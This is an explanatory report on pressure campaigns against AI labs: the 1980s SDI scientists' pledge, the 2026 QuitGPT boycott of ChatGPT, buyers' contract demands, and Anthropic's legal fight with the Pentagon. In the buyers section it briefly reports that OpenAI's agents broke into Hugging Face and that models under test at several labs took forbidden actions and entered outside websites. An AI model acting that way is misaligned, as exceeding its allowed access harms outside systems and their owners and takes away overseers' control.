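In the summer of 1985, Lisbeth Gronlund, then a graduate student at Cornell, and three physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed it, including 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*.

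The pledge did not leave the programme short of researchers. In the first months of 1986 the office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals and had money for only 10 percent of them, its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times. Science for the People reported that SDI's payments to universities, in constant dollars, rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, then fell to $101 million in 1987. James Ionson, who ran the grants, had wanted the most brilliant minds in the country, but he later said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one".

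Most of the people who could have stopped the work did not sign. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories seldom control where their funding comes from, so for some of them signing would have meant promising to resign, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Some of these scientists instead wrote to Congress, asking it to limit the programme to exploratory research.

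The professors had other sources of money, though a Pentagon official had told the Senate that he didn't want to fund researchers who publicly rejected the Pentagon's aims. Graduate students may also have felt pressure to join the boycott, since the professors who judged their work were signing. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina shared the signers' worries about the programme but urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues to refuse.

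The pledge probably did more damage in Congress. In the autumn of 1985 the programme's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, said that only a few "diehards" opposed him. A year later he admitted that the campaign was "having a lot of impact", and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. Over the same period Congress gave the programme a shrinking share of what Reagan asked for, as the figures in Physics Today's *SDI* show:

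| Fiscal year | Requested | Approved | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | 19% |
| 1986 | $4.0 billion | $3.1 billion | 22% |
| 1987 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion | 35% |

Congress settled the 1987 budget a few months after the organisers published their results, so the pledge could have influenced it. But the budget still more than doubled in two years, and the pledge was one of several reasons for the cuts. Congress was also trying to reduce the deficit. In May 1986, 49 senators had complained that spending on the shield was growing faster than the technology justified, and technical reports kept finding new problems with it. A congressional aide who worked on the subject told Science for the People that "it all adds up", but that he couldn't separate the effect of the boycott from the rest.

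President Clinton cancelled SDI in 1993, before it had got beyond research and development. Gronlund credits the opposition of scientists in general, though as an organiser of the pledge she is not a neutral judge. By then the Soviet Union, whose missiles the shield was meant to stop, no longer existed. The physicists had helped to shrink the project but had not ended it, since Clinton's Pentagon went on working on a more modest missile defence.

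### Would a few willing experts be enough?

The main objection to refusal pledges is that a project with enough money can always find someone to do the work. This is the replacement argument applied to a group, and SDI's experience supports it. More than half of the leading physicists refused SDI funding, yet the program still had a surplus of applicants. A frontier lab is in an even better position, because it can pay more than the Pentagon paid professors and can make up for some lost talent with a large computing budget. Lab employees have also been less willing to act than the physicists were, since few signed even Pacing the Frontier, which did not ask them to refuse any work.

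The objection is weaker where very few people have the necessary skills. Science for the People cites 18 prominent West German scientists who declared in 1957 that they would not help to make atomic weapons, and claims that this "completely killed" a government bomb project. That overstates their effect, because West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 that it would not build such weapons. Still, the country could hardly have replaced its leading nuclear physicists, while the professors who refused SDI grants were easier to replace. Some AI researchers may be as hard to replace as the physicists, at least until AI can do their work, so a refusal by a few dozen of them could delay a lab by months.

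Those researchers would also need to know exactly what they were refusing. A physicist could easily tell whether a grant came from the SDI office, and a biologist knew whether an experiment was on Berg's list. At a frontier lab, work on superintelligence isn't separate from work on ordinary products. The training run that might one day produce superintelligence also produces next year's coding assistant, and an engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug in the training software is already automating AI research a little. Nearly everyone could therefore sign a pledge against "building superintelligence" and keep doing the same work.

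A narrower pledge could work better. The researchers who design new models could promise not to build any whose reasoning people can't read, which is what Mikita Balesni wanted rival labs to agree on. The promise could take effect only once a stated number of researchers at each of the main labs had signed. These researchers are few and have rare skills. They would have to agree on a test for readability, but that is much easier than agreeing on what counts as superintelligence. Including several labs would also address the worry that refusing at one company merely helps its competitors. After the dismissals at OpenAI, the organisers would have to recruit quietly.

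Scientists outside the labs could copy the KAIST boycott by refusing to write papers with a lab's staff, host them or send them students. The labs do most of their research themselves, so losing collaborators would hurt them less than it would have hurt KAIST. Losing students would hurt the labs more than losing collaborators, because a lab that needs the best graduates every year has to care what their professors tell them about it. Professors can stop recommending a lab without risking their own jobs.

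## Do subscription cancellation campaigns hurt AI companies?

Customers who object to an AI company's conduct can leave with far less risk than employees, who may lose shares or a visa. Cancelling a chatbot subscription takes a minute, and rivals charge about the same. But a standard ChatGPT subscription brings in only $240 a year, so a boycott needs many participants to noticeably reduce revenue. The largest attempt so far, a campaign against OpenAI called QuitGPT, claims at least four million participants. It probably cost the company less than 1 percent of its revenue, though the wider public anger it drew on may have helped change a military contract.

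### How QuitGPT began

In September 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. The gifts became public in January 2026, and Everything-PR reports that together they were the largest donation in the fund's filing for the second half of 2025. The couple also gave separately to Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC. ABP Live's *Why Are People Boycotting ChatGPT?* reports that Brockman connected the MAGA Inc. donation to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. OpenAI says its executives' political gifts are personal.

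QuitGPT started in early February. Its organisers, some of them anonymous, described themselves as democracy activists. Their second complaint was that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) screened résumés with a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The government's inventory of its AI systems confirms this, according to Particle.news' *QuitGPT Pushes ChatGPT Cancellations Over Brockman Donation to Trump PAC*. The tool sorts job applicants and does not choose whom to deport, but it tied ChatGPT to an agency that many ChatGPT users were angry with.

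QuitGPT's organisers picked ChatGPT because they thought its lead was fragile. On their website in February, they argued that OpenAI was losing money and market share, and that ChatGPT's users were mostly young and progressive and often didn't know about the alternatives. If the campaign could make an example of OpenAI, they argued, other chief executives would "think twice before they get in bed with Trump".

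The campaign quickly attracted well-known supporters. The actor Mark Ruffalo backed it, and the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman became one of its driving forces, according to VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026). Scott Galloway, an American marketing professor, was already urging people to cancel their technology subscriptions. Analytics Insight's *AI Outrage Sparks 'QuitGPT' Movement as Users Ditch ChatGPT Paid Plans* reports that one of his videos inspired QuitGPT. The organisers say QuitGPT helped persuade him to focus his own campaign on ChatGPT.

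QuitGPT's organisers at first wanted OpenAI's executives to stop all donations to Trump, to Republicans and to the industry's super PAC. Meeting this demand would have cost the company itself nothing. After OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, QuitGPT also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers set out both demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech workers disclose information safely. They said they would end the boycott only once someone had verified that OpenAI had met the demands.

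Very little of this concerned catastrophic risk. The February website also blamed OpenAI for users' psychotic episodes, emotional dependence on chatbots, advertising, the environmental cost of data centres and the company's retreat from its non-profit mission. It did not mention AI escaping human control, and the closest it came was a line about employees who had quit over their leaders' "lies, deception and recklessness". The organisers say they are not against AI, and they suggested Claude and Gemini as replacements, although Anthropic and Google are trying to build equally powerful models.

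### What the participants had done

The organisers' totals grew fast, partly because they counted more kinds of participation:

| When | Claimed total | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 17,000 | People who pledged on the website that they had cancelled or would cancel |
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Website sign-ups and people who had shared the campaign on social media |
| About 1 March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, shared posts and website sign-ups |
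| Early March | 2.5 million | "Participants", with no breakdown |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data" |

TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports the 17,000 pledges, and Farrant explains what the 1.5 million includes in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) describes the June total.

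Particle.news noted that the figures of 17,000 and 700,000 were both circulating in February. So most of the apparent leap came from counting people who had shared a post, and only about one participant in 40 had pledged to cancel. Share counts also don't show whether five shares came from one person or five.

A more useful number is the organisers' estimate, given to Psst.org, that they directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, out of 4.5 million people who had joined by their count. Psst.org did not verify either figure. The organisers had every reason to estimate high, but their figure is still fewer than one cancellation for every 20 participants. They also claimed to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no listed shares whose price could fall, so this can only be a guess at what investors would have paid for the lost revenue.

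### How long did people stay angry?

The best independent evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that American uninstalls of ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February, the day after the Pentagon agreement, were 295 percent higher than on Friday, or about four times as many. Over the previous 30 days, the average daily change had been 9 percent. One-star reviews rose 775 percent that Saturday.

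Lee gave no absolute number of uninstalls, so the rise could represent a small part of ChatGPT's users. The number of Americans using the app fell 13 percent that Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since people use ChatGPT for work and school, which stop at the weekend. Daily use was down only 2 percent from the previous week. Worldwide, it rose 3 percent on the Monday.

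The anger lasted for weeks, though. Uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March at about three times their usual level, according to Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*. In April they were still 132 percent higher than a year earlier, as Bonifield, in *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*, reported from Sensor Tower's data. But ChatGPT also had 78 percent more monthly users than a year earlier, and more users delete more apps. Dividing one by the other leaves a rise of about 30 percent per user, if both figures cover the same countries. By June uninstalls had fallen closer to average, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*

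App rankings are weaker evidence because they reflect how many people install an app, not how many abandon another. On 28 February Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, pushing ChatGPT into second place. Most of its climb came before the Pentagon deal, although many reports treated the ranking as the public's verdict on that deal. Lee put Claude at 124th on 28 January and a little over 20 places from the top on 22 February. Fortune (2026) pointed to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

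None of this measures cancelled subscriptions. Deleting an app does not stop the monthly payment, and someone who cancels may keep using the free version. YipitData has more direct evidence from tracking the purchases of a panel of American consumers. Of those who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025, 80.4 percent still had a ChatGPT subscription six months later. About a fifth had left during the months of the boycott, or roughly 3.6 percent a month. Without the same figure for an earlier half-year, nobody can tell how many left because of the boycott. YipitData also warns that it may have missed some cancellations, so the true share who left could be higher.

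OpenAI had about 50 million paying consumers in February. If 3.6 percent of them leave in an ordinary month, it loses 1.8 million a month, or 60,000 a day. The 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT's organisers estimate would equal a little over three days of normal losses.

The campaign had no visible effect in its first weeks, when it was mainly about the Brockman donation. Malik (2026) reported in *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users* that OpenAI announced on 27 February that January and February were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers. The announcement left out people who quit, so it could conceal some cancellations, but not so many that OpenAI would have had to explain them to investors.

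### How much money did OpenAI lose?

If all four million participants in the June total stopped using ChatGPT for a year, and one in ten had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose 400,000 × $20 × 12, or $96 million. Its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, so the loss would be about 0.5 percent of that.

One in ten is a generous assumption. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February and over 50 million consumer subscribers, according to Search Engine Land, so only about one user in 18 was paying. Other assumptions give these results:

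| Assumption | Subscriptions lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' estimate of cancellations | 200,000 | $48 million | 0.2% |
| One in ten of 4 million paid $20 | 400,000 | $96 million | 0.5% |
| One in ten of 4 million paid $8 | 400,000 | $38 million | 0.2% |
| All 4 million paid $20 | 4 million | $960 million | 4.8% |

The $8 is the American price of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan with advertising. Muppidi reported in The Information that at the start of 2026 OpenAI expected most subscribers to its $20 plan to move down to Go. The company forecast that the $20 plan would shrink from 44 million subscribers to 9 million within the year, while Go would grow from 3 million to 112 million, according to Where's Your Ed At. The forecast loss of 35 million subscribers is 175 times as many as QuitGPT claims to have taken away, so a fall in the $20 plan's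 numbers would not be evidence that the boycott was working.

Meanwhile, ChatGPT kept growing. It had more than 1.1 billion monthly users by May and about 1.2 billion weekly users by September. OpenAI reported that messages rose in every age group in the first quarter, including among the young people QuitGPT was trying hardest to reach.

OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and then several monthly sales targets in 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* found, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). But the deadline for the user target passed a month before QuitGPT existed, and the *Journal* linked the missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses. It also mentioned that subscribers were defecting, without giving a reason.

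Competition explains most of ChatGPT's loss of market share too. Its share fell below half for the first time in March, the month when uninstalls peaked, and was 46.4 percent in May. Google's Gemini had 27.7 percent by then, helped by being built into Android phones and Google's other products. The boycott may have contributed a little by spreading the message that switching was easy.

### Did the boycott change the Pentagon contract?

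OpenAI changed the contract within three days. The original text, published on 28 February, barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Critics noticed that this left out information that is for sale. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and finances from data brokers, and an AI model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone.

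Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to rework the agreement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 2 March OpenAI announced the new terms and added them to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under these terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban explicitly covers commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

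This was a real but narrow concession on surveillance. The word "intentionally" may still allow the military to gather data on Americans while looking for someone else. When Axios reported the new language, neither side had formally signed it. The San Antonio Observer's *OpenAI Updates Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits Negotiations Looked 'Sloppy'* reported critics' complaints that the full contract was still secret, so outsiders could not check how the new clauses fitted with the rest.

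QuitGPT won no concessions on weapons. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, noted that Altman had mentioned no change in that area. The contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI argued that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons anyway, because such weapons would need a model on board and OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud.

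Legal and press criticism seems the best explanation for the change, because the amendment closed a specific gap that those critics had pointed out. QuitGPT had accused OpenAI in general terms of agreeing to mass surveillance and "killer robots". If managers had mainly been trying to satisfy the boycotters, they would probably have made a concession on weapons as well.

OpenAI's staff also had a part in it. Some had already signed the open letter against both uses. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reported that Altman announced the amendment in a memo to employees and then posted it publicly. He told them that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". QuitGPT's organisers cite his admission as a sign of their success, but Altman was apologising for how he had announced the deal and did not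 say that making it was wrong.

Users' anger may have made OpenAI treat the contract as urgent. The company could see people deleting its app that Saturday, and Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X. But many of those users were probably reacting to the news itself and would have left even without QuitGPT. The campaign's rally outside OpenAI's headquarters was planned for 3 March, the day after the amendment. No published message shows that managers considered cancellations when they decided to reopen the contract.

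On this evidence, the critics determined what changed, while staff and users together made OpenAI act quickly. OpenAI gave up little by making the change, because it kept its contract and the Pentagon said it had never wanted to spy on Americans. Uninstalls peaked a week later, so the change didn't win people back at once. In The Intercept's (2026) view, the company's muddled explanations had only raised more doubts about it.

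QuitGPT also got part of what it wanted on donations when the Brockmans dropped their second gift to Leading the Future. QuitGPT had been asking for this since February, but the Brockmans acted only after staff complained in May, and those complaints were probably the more important cause. However, the complaints were partly about OpenAI's reputation, which QuitGPT had spent three months attacking. Neither Brockman nor Altman is known to have promised to stop donating to Trump.

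### Why a small loss might still matter

A sceptic could argue that QuitGPT even helped OpenAI, because more than nine in ten users pay nothing and the company has to pay for the computing power to answer their questions. *Quit ChatGPT* (Bregman, 2026) said that OpenAI was on track to lose $14 billion that year and that users could speed its decline, but free users who leave slightly reduce that loss.

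This objection was stronger before ChatGPT carried advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in early 2026, and Huang found that ChatGPT showed more than seven times as many in May as in March. The company expects advertising to provide 36 percent of its revenue by 2030, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go*. If that plan works, OpenAI will lose money when free users leave, though for now the loss from each one is likely to be tiny.

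Business customers are harder for the boycotters to reach. OpenAI had over nine million paying business users in February, and an employee can't cancel the company's subscription by deleting an app at home. The ICE résumé tool that helped prompt the campaign was also bought by an institution, so no consumer could cancel it. QuitGPT has begun to press institutions too. Its organisers say one supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to end a contract worth more than a million dollars a year. That contract would be worth as much as about 4,200 individual subscriptions at $20 a month.

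The stronger argument for the boycott is that it can frighten people OpenAI depends on more than any subscriber, such as investors. By June the company had reportedly filed confidential papers for a possible stock listing, and user growth was a large part of its appeal to investors. The report of its missed targets in April showed how closely investors were watching. OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait", but shares in Oracle, which supplies it with computing power, fell 7.7 percent, and shares in SoftBank, which has invested in it, fell 10 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. If investors feared that cancellations were the start of a trend, OpenAI's valuation could fall by far more than the $48 million or $96 million in lost sales.

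They would need to believe in the trend, however, and the uninstalls faded within months. On the day of the Pentagon deal, OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, enough to cover a loss of $96 million a year for more than a thousand years.

Damage to the brand can also make it harder to recruit and keep staff. QuitGPT's organisers say many people in the industry have thanked them, and some said they might leave their jobs to join the campaign. They name none of these people. They also say "some big employee resignations" followed the launch, but this does not show that the boycott caused any of them. Still, a public campaign can help employees who already want to object, because they can tell their managers that customers agree with them.

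### Could a boycott work for AI safety?

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott based on catastrophic risk. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argued that the frontier labs were knowingly doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous without public consent", and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan for the risks. He quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10 percent. There is no sign so far that Marcus's appeal has drawn nearly as many people as QuitGPT.

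Marcus's boycott asks much more of people than QuitGPT did, because they have to give up every chatbot. Bregman has said that the most effective consumer boycotts are "narrow, and they are easy", and QuitGPT was both because it named one company and suggested several replacements. Even people who give up every chatbot will still use AI, because it already runs inside search engines, email, banking and phones, as Stacker's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out. The people who pay most are also the least likely to stop. Apptopia (2026), another app-data company, found that almost none of the heaviest users of AI apps quit from one month to the next.

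The demands that matter most for safety would also cost a company far more than a contract amendment would. In the table of expected losses, a boycott of the hypothetical lab had to threaten about a quarter of all subscriptions to win a three-month delay. A quarter of OpenAI's consumer subscribers would be 12.5 million people, more than 60 times the cancellations QuitGPT claims.

A safety boycott would be more likely to succeed if it copied QuitGPT's design and asked for something small. For instance, campaigners could ask subscribers to leave OpenAI until it gives outside evaluators the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI could grant this on its own, and customers could switch to Anthropic, which already gives METR better terms. Campaigners could check whether OpenAI had complied by asking the evaluators.

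## What can business and government buyers demand from AI developers?

A business that spends $10 million a year on AI brings a lab as much revenue as about 42,000 people with a standard ChatGPT subscription. The 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT claims would equal the loss of about five such customers. A large buyer also negotiates a contract, so it can ask for something specific. But businesses have mostly used this power to protect their own data. The US Department of Defense made the most determined attempt by a buyer to change a lab's safety limits when it tried to get Anthropic to remove two of them.

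### How much the labs depend on large buyers

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. At the end of September 2026, about 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million with it over the previous year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10 percent. In 2025, two customers each provided 12 percent, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. OpenAI depends more on consumers, but in March 2026 it said businesses already provided more than 40 percent of its revenue.

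Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a stronger position than any ordinary customer. Sales through these three cloud companies brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) reported in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*. The cloud companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest to Anthropic.

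Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Anthropic's costs are much harder to cut. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned that the company's commitments to cloud companies could squeeze its margins if demand slowed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on sales of $11.6 billion. If each of its five largest customers provided 5 percent of those sales, losing two of them would have cut revenue by $1.16 billion, enough to wipe out the profit if costs had stayed the same.

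Anthropic could probably have sold the spare computing power to someone else. It lists a shortage of computing power among its main business risks, and a company that can't meet demand will soon replace a customer that leaves. Leaving can also hurt the buyer. ITPro cites a poll of 500 American executives in which 47 percent said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut down the next day. A buyer can threaten to leave much more credibly if its software already works with several companies' models.

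### What buyers can ask for

Most of what buyers ask for concerns the service they receive. Very little of it affects how a lab trains its models.

| Instrument | What a buyer can get | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Answers about encryption, data storage and staff access | Only on whether the lab trains on the buyer's data |
| Contract clauses | Test results, notice of incidents, a right to audit | Rarely, since they usually cover only the buyer's own service |
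| Required certification | An auditor's confirmation that the lab follows set procedures | Partly, but with no limit on how dangerous a model may be |
| Insurance conditions | Cover for companies that test the AI they use | Hardly at all |
| Cloud companies' rules | Tests and content filters before customers get a model | Not so far, though a cloud company could refuse a model because of how a lab trained it |

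Buyers changed one training practice, the use of their own data. In early 2023 OpenAI could use what business customers sent through its programming interface to improve its models. Developers objected, and in March OpenAI stopped doing so unless a customer agreed. Over the next few months Samsung and Apple restricted their staff's use of ChatGPT because they feared leaks. In August OpenAI launched a business version of ChatGPT and promised not to train on customers' data. Rival labs now make similar promises. The buyers wanted something that protected them directly, and OpenAI could grant it without making its models less capable.

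Incident clauses normally require a supplier to tell a customer about a breach of that customer's data. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 but, as far as anyone has reported, did not touch the data of OpenAI's other customers, so a typical clause would not have required OpenAI to tell them. A buyer could ask for a broader clause requiring the lab to report within 72 hours any case in which a model in training or testing gets into an outside system. The buyer would still depend on the lab to notice the incident and admit it. Audit rights seldom help, because suppliers usually offer an outside auditor's report instead of access.

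Certification has a similar limit. FedRAMP, the US government's security approval for cloud services, covers how a service protects information. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have procedures for managing AI risks, including during development, but the company largely decides which risks are acceptable. A lab could hold both certificates while training a model it had no way to control.

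Insurers affect the companies that use AI more than those that build it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. A business that loses this cover has a reason to choose a model less likely to cause claims. Some specialist insurers offer cover for AI agents that pass regular tests. But a lab like Anthropic, which had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments in June, can pay most claims itself, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

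The cloud companies could ask for more than anyone, since they can refuse to sell a model. But they compete to offer new models quickly. Amazon and Microsoft both added R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, within about ten days of its release in January 2025. They also profit from the labs' growth. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, according to Alba and colleagues. Making Anthropic train its models more slowly would reduce the value of Amazon's investment.

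### Have buyers used this power over safety?

There is very little evidence that business and government buyers have made demands of AI developers. One partial example concerns xAI, whose chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, was about to announce a deal with xAI but dropped it, according to WIRED. GSA signed a deal with xAI after all in late September.

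The incidents of 2026 appear to have had even less effect on buyers. According to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Meta all reported from July onwards that models under test had taken unplanned or forbidden actions, and that some had entered outside websites. Nobody has reported a large customer leaving one of these companies or winning a new safety clause because of the incidents. Business contracts are usually confidential, so some customers may have renegotiated in private.

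Anthropic's growth did slow that summer. Its revenue rose 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, which was disappointing by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes this to three causes unrelated to catastrophic risk: unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and problems over how long Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model.

Buyers have little incentive to act on such risks. A company that changes supplier pays the whole cost of switching, while nearly all the benefit of a more careful lab goes to other people. A business has more reason to care about AI agents that work on its own systems, because it may have to pay for the damage if one of those agents attacks someone else.

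Anthropic itself announced the clearest slowdown in training that autumn. On 30 November Amodei said the company would spend six extra weeks on safety before starting large-scale training of each new model, at least until January. No customer is reported to have asked for this.

### What governments require when they buy AI

A government can do something that a bank can't, which is to write one rule for hundreds of contracts. The main rules ask for quite different things:

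| Buyer | Rule | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | White House budget office memo, April 2025 | Get consent before training commercial models on non-public government data, make it possible to switch supplier, and allow continued testing |
| US federal agencies | Executive order of July 2025 and budget office memo of December 2025 | Supply language models that are truthful and politically neutral, with documents that describe the model and its permitted uses |
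| US Department of Defense | Memo from the defence secretary, January 2026 | Accept "any lawful use" of its AI |
| California | Governor's order, March 2026 | Explain its safeguards against illegal content, bias and violations of civil rights, once officials have written the certification |
| UK departments | Procurement guidance, 2024 | Disclose, if asked, how it uses AI in its bid or its service |
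| EU public bodies | Model contract clauses, 2025 | For high-risk uses, manage risks, check training data, keep records and accept audits |

The American neutrality rule affects training most directly, because a lab has to shape a model's political answers during training. The European clauses cover the quality of training data, but they are optional for public bodies. None of the rules requires a developer to show that its model can't escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon.

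Federal testing of AI models for dangerous abilities is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order provides for tests run by the National Security Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Senate bill would address incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The bill would be closer to what a safety-minded buyer needs.

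### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. Its only prohibitions were on mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare, and a few lesser uses that it later agreed to permit. These facts, which neither side disputed, come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic could not check whether the military followed its prohibitions, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. It also could not change or switch off a model it had delivered.

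In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar words into every contract for AI services. Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons but gave up the others. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

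Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

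Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Hegseth issued his formal designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close here".

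The lost contract was a minor threat to Anthropic, since its $100 million a year was less than 1 percent of what the company earned in the first half of 2026. The ban on dealings with defence contractors was far more dangerous, because many of Anthropic's business customers also sell to the military. The government was running a market campaign like the Rainforest Action Network's against Boise Cascade, but backed by an official order. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what would happen if they kept dealing with it. The company told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

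Anthropic still did not give in. Accepting the terms would also have harmed the company, since many of its staff had joined for its principles. It could also reasonably hope that a court would block the measures before most customers left.

### Two courts reach different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, less than four weeks after Trump's announcement. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, giving more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

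On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic had no technical means of sabotaging Claude once the military had it. Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to boycott the company. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

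The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more. Its decision depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

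Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not legal grounds for a blacklist, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reasoning could affect every frontier lab, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. If that training can make a supplier a security risk, a lab that wants military contracts has a reason to train its models to refuse less. Buyers rarely influence how a lab trains its models, and in this case their influence encourages fewer safeguards.

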